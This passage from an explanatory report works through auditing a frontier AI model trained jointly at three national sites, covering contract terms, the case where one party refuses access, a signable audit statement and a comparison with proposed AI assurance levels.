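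Alternatively, a local auditor in each country can do the work and report to a lead auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, makes the lead auditor responsible for coordinating specialist subcontractors. It divides their work by subject, such as security or biosafety, but a consortium could divide it by country. The lead would draw the random sample and set the tolerance. Each local auditor would rerun the sampled stretches of training on site and send back only hashes and verdicts.

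The lead then has to trust people it can't supervise. It can withhold the recorded hashes so that a lazy auditor can't copy them instead of repeating the work. But C also knows the hashes and could pass them to a dishonest local auditor. A second local team, chosen by A and B, would make this harder. For its highest level of assurance, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several independently selected teams that share no dependencies.

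With a jointly run facility, the parties do not have to rely on one country's auditors. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls infrastructure that all sides trust "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list building it as an unsolved task. A single facility would also require the parties to send their data to one country, which brings back the legal barriers. A sealed cluster at each site, as described earlier, would avoid that transfer.

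A combination is probably best for the worked example. Local auditors could test A and B, where the lead can check their work in person. C would have a sealed cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that physical access can often replace technical methods that aren't ready. If nobody can build the cluster in time, inspectors from all three countries could watch C repeat the sampled stretches on its own chips, though this would give them less protection against tampering.

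### What the contract has to settle

C's duties to the auditor come almost entirely from its contract with the other parties. The parties have to agree on five things before the first local step.

The access clause should name the files, chips and staff that the auditor may examine, and say how much notice the auditor must give. It should also require each party to supply whatever the Commission can demand from the coordinator. The parties should obtain any export licences and data-transfer approvals in advance, then audit a trial round at each site. If C's government blocks the trial audit, A and B will find out before they spend \$17 million on the run.

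Retention periods should reflect how long the parties may be held responsible for the model. The Commission can fine a provider for up to five years after a violation, and investigations can extend this to ten years, not counting time in court. Keeping the site and merge records for ten years costs almost nothing. At the price assumed earlier, storing all the updates for that long would cost about \$1.4 million, while storing one full checkpoint per site per round would cost \$10 million. The parties could keep all those checkpoints until the auditor has signed and the period for objections has ended, then keep only the ones for the stretches of training that the auditor tested.

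The contract should make refusal a breach in itself, so that A and B don't have to prove what C was hiding. Baker and colleagues mention this option and a stronger one, in which the others presume that a refusing party has broken the underlying rule, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The presumption would be hard on a company whose government forbade it to cooperate. The contract could reduce the penalty in that case, but the auditor would still lack the evidence. If C refuses during training, the coordinator can stop merging its updates. That threat disappears after the last merge, so the parties should hold back part of C's payment until the audit is complete.

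The parties need to agree on a technical referee for disputes, the software for repeating disputed steps, and whether anyone may sell the model while a dispute is pending. Arbitration is probably better than a national court, because most countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with limited exceptions.

The duties to provide access and retain files should continue if C leaves, goes bankrupt or changes owners. Any custodian of a departing party's files should be in that party's country, since sending the files abroad might be illegal.

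### C refuses access

Suppose the run is finished and A and B have cooperated fully, but C won't let anyone examine its data, checkpoints, chips or staff. The coordinator still has C's 1,000 updates, so the auditor can recompute every merge and confirm what C sent and how much each update counted. The auditor can also compare C's signed records with one another and check any proofs that C attached to its updates, such as those of George and colleagues.

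Other people may be willing to talk. The AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool for engineers, contractors and others with professional ties to a provider (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). C's engineers might qualify, since C did part of the model's training for the provider. The auditor could also ask C's chip suppliers for delivery records.

Without a witness, though, the auditor has only C's description of 4 trillion tokens and of the data behind 20 per cent of the computation. The table below summarises the evidence for all three sites. "Stated" means the auditor has only the party's word. "Recorded" means the party fixed the details in a signed record at the time. "Sampled" means an independent tester checked a random selection. "Observed" means the evidence comes from inspections, bills or equipment outside the party's control.

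| Claim | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of each round | Sampled | Sampled | Recorded |
| Data | Sampled | Sampled | Stated |
| Procedure of the local steps | Sampled | Sampled | Recorded |
| Computation | Observed (chip inspection) | Observed (cloud bills) | Recorded |
| Completeness | Observed, to within 2 per cent | Observed for rented chips, to within 2 per cent | Stated |

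C's data are only "stated" even though C published their Merkle root, because no independent party has opened the files it was computed from. The grid leaves out the merges and version 0, both of which the auditor has checked in full.

How the findings combine depends on the claim. Amounts of computation can be added together, so the auditor can still draw some conclusions about the total. A and B account for $9.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP, so the model is above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ unless C did less than about a sixth of the work it declared. A claim that the total stayed below some limit would depend on C's figure, because C might have done more than it declared.

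By contrast, a claim that the whole run used no unlicensed books is true only if it is true at every site. Strong evidence from A and B can't compensate for missing evidence from C, so the whole claim gets C's grade.

The parties can't solve this by subtracting C's updates from the finished model, because A and B trained from versions that already contained them. Repeating the run without C would cost about \$13.6 million. If they release the model anyway, the Commission can evaluate it and may ask the provider to withdraw it. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until its provider proves compliance could hurt more than a fine. The threat of such an order might persuade C to cooperate if it expects to earn money from European sales.

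### A conclusion the auditor could sign

The auditor shouldn't accuse C of using other data, since a refusal doesn't prove that. It also shouldn't approve the model's history as a whole. Assuming exact repeatability, it could sign the following:

> We regenerated the starting weights from the recorded seed and recomputed all 1,000 merges. The results match the recorded versions, and the released file matches version 1,000. At sites A and B, which account for 80 per cent of the declared computation, we repeated all the recorded waits and 294 randomly chosen 50-step stretches per site. Every result matched the record. If 1 per cent of the stretches at either site had been false, we would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The texts we sampled fitted the parties' descriptions. Chip inspections at A and cloud bills for B agree with the declared computation to within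 2 per cent. We cannot rule out undeclared training of up to $1.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP on these chips, or training on chips unknown to us. Site C refused us access to its data, checkpoints, chips and staff. We can confirm which updates C sent and how the coordinator used them, but not how C produced them. We therefore express no opinion on C's data, local training or computation, on the data used for the model as a whole, or on whether its training history is complete.

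A regulator could rely on the first three paragraphs without trusting C. A customer who only wants to know whether the model learned from a particular archive would get no answer, even if A and B passed every test.

### Comparison with proposed assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. Its cost estimates are very uncertain, and its dates for the higher levels depend on substantial investment beginning soon.

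| Level | Basis of the conclusion | What may go undetected | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests of one system; mostly the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | \$300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Direct evidence from samples, gathered over months | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training | \$1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
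| AAL-3, high | Access to everything, with continuous monitoring for years | Collusion between several parties, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Checks designed to withstand active deception | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The audit of A and B uses some methods from AAL-3, such as accounting for computation and cryptographic records of training. But AAL-3 also requires the authority to examine any system and interview all relevant staff, which C refused. For C, the auditor has little more than the statements that an AAL-1 audit relies on. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges the whole after examining only part of it. Awarding this model AAL-3 because 80 per cent of the computation passed would be such an error.

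The comparison is approximate, because the levels apply to one company's safety and security practices, not to a training run shared by several. Collusion, which an AAL-3 audit can miss, is also a greater concern when three parties and a coordinator all want the same model to pass. AAL-4 is closer to what a consortium across rival states would need. *Frontier AI Auditing* links it to arms control and possible agreements between the United States and China, and says governments would probably have to take part. The auditors might also need security clearances and colleagues from several jurisdictions.
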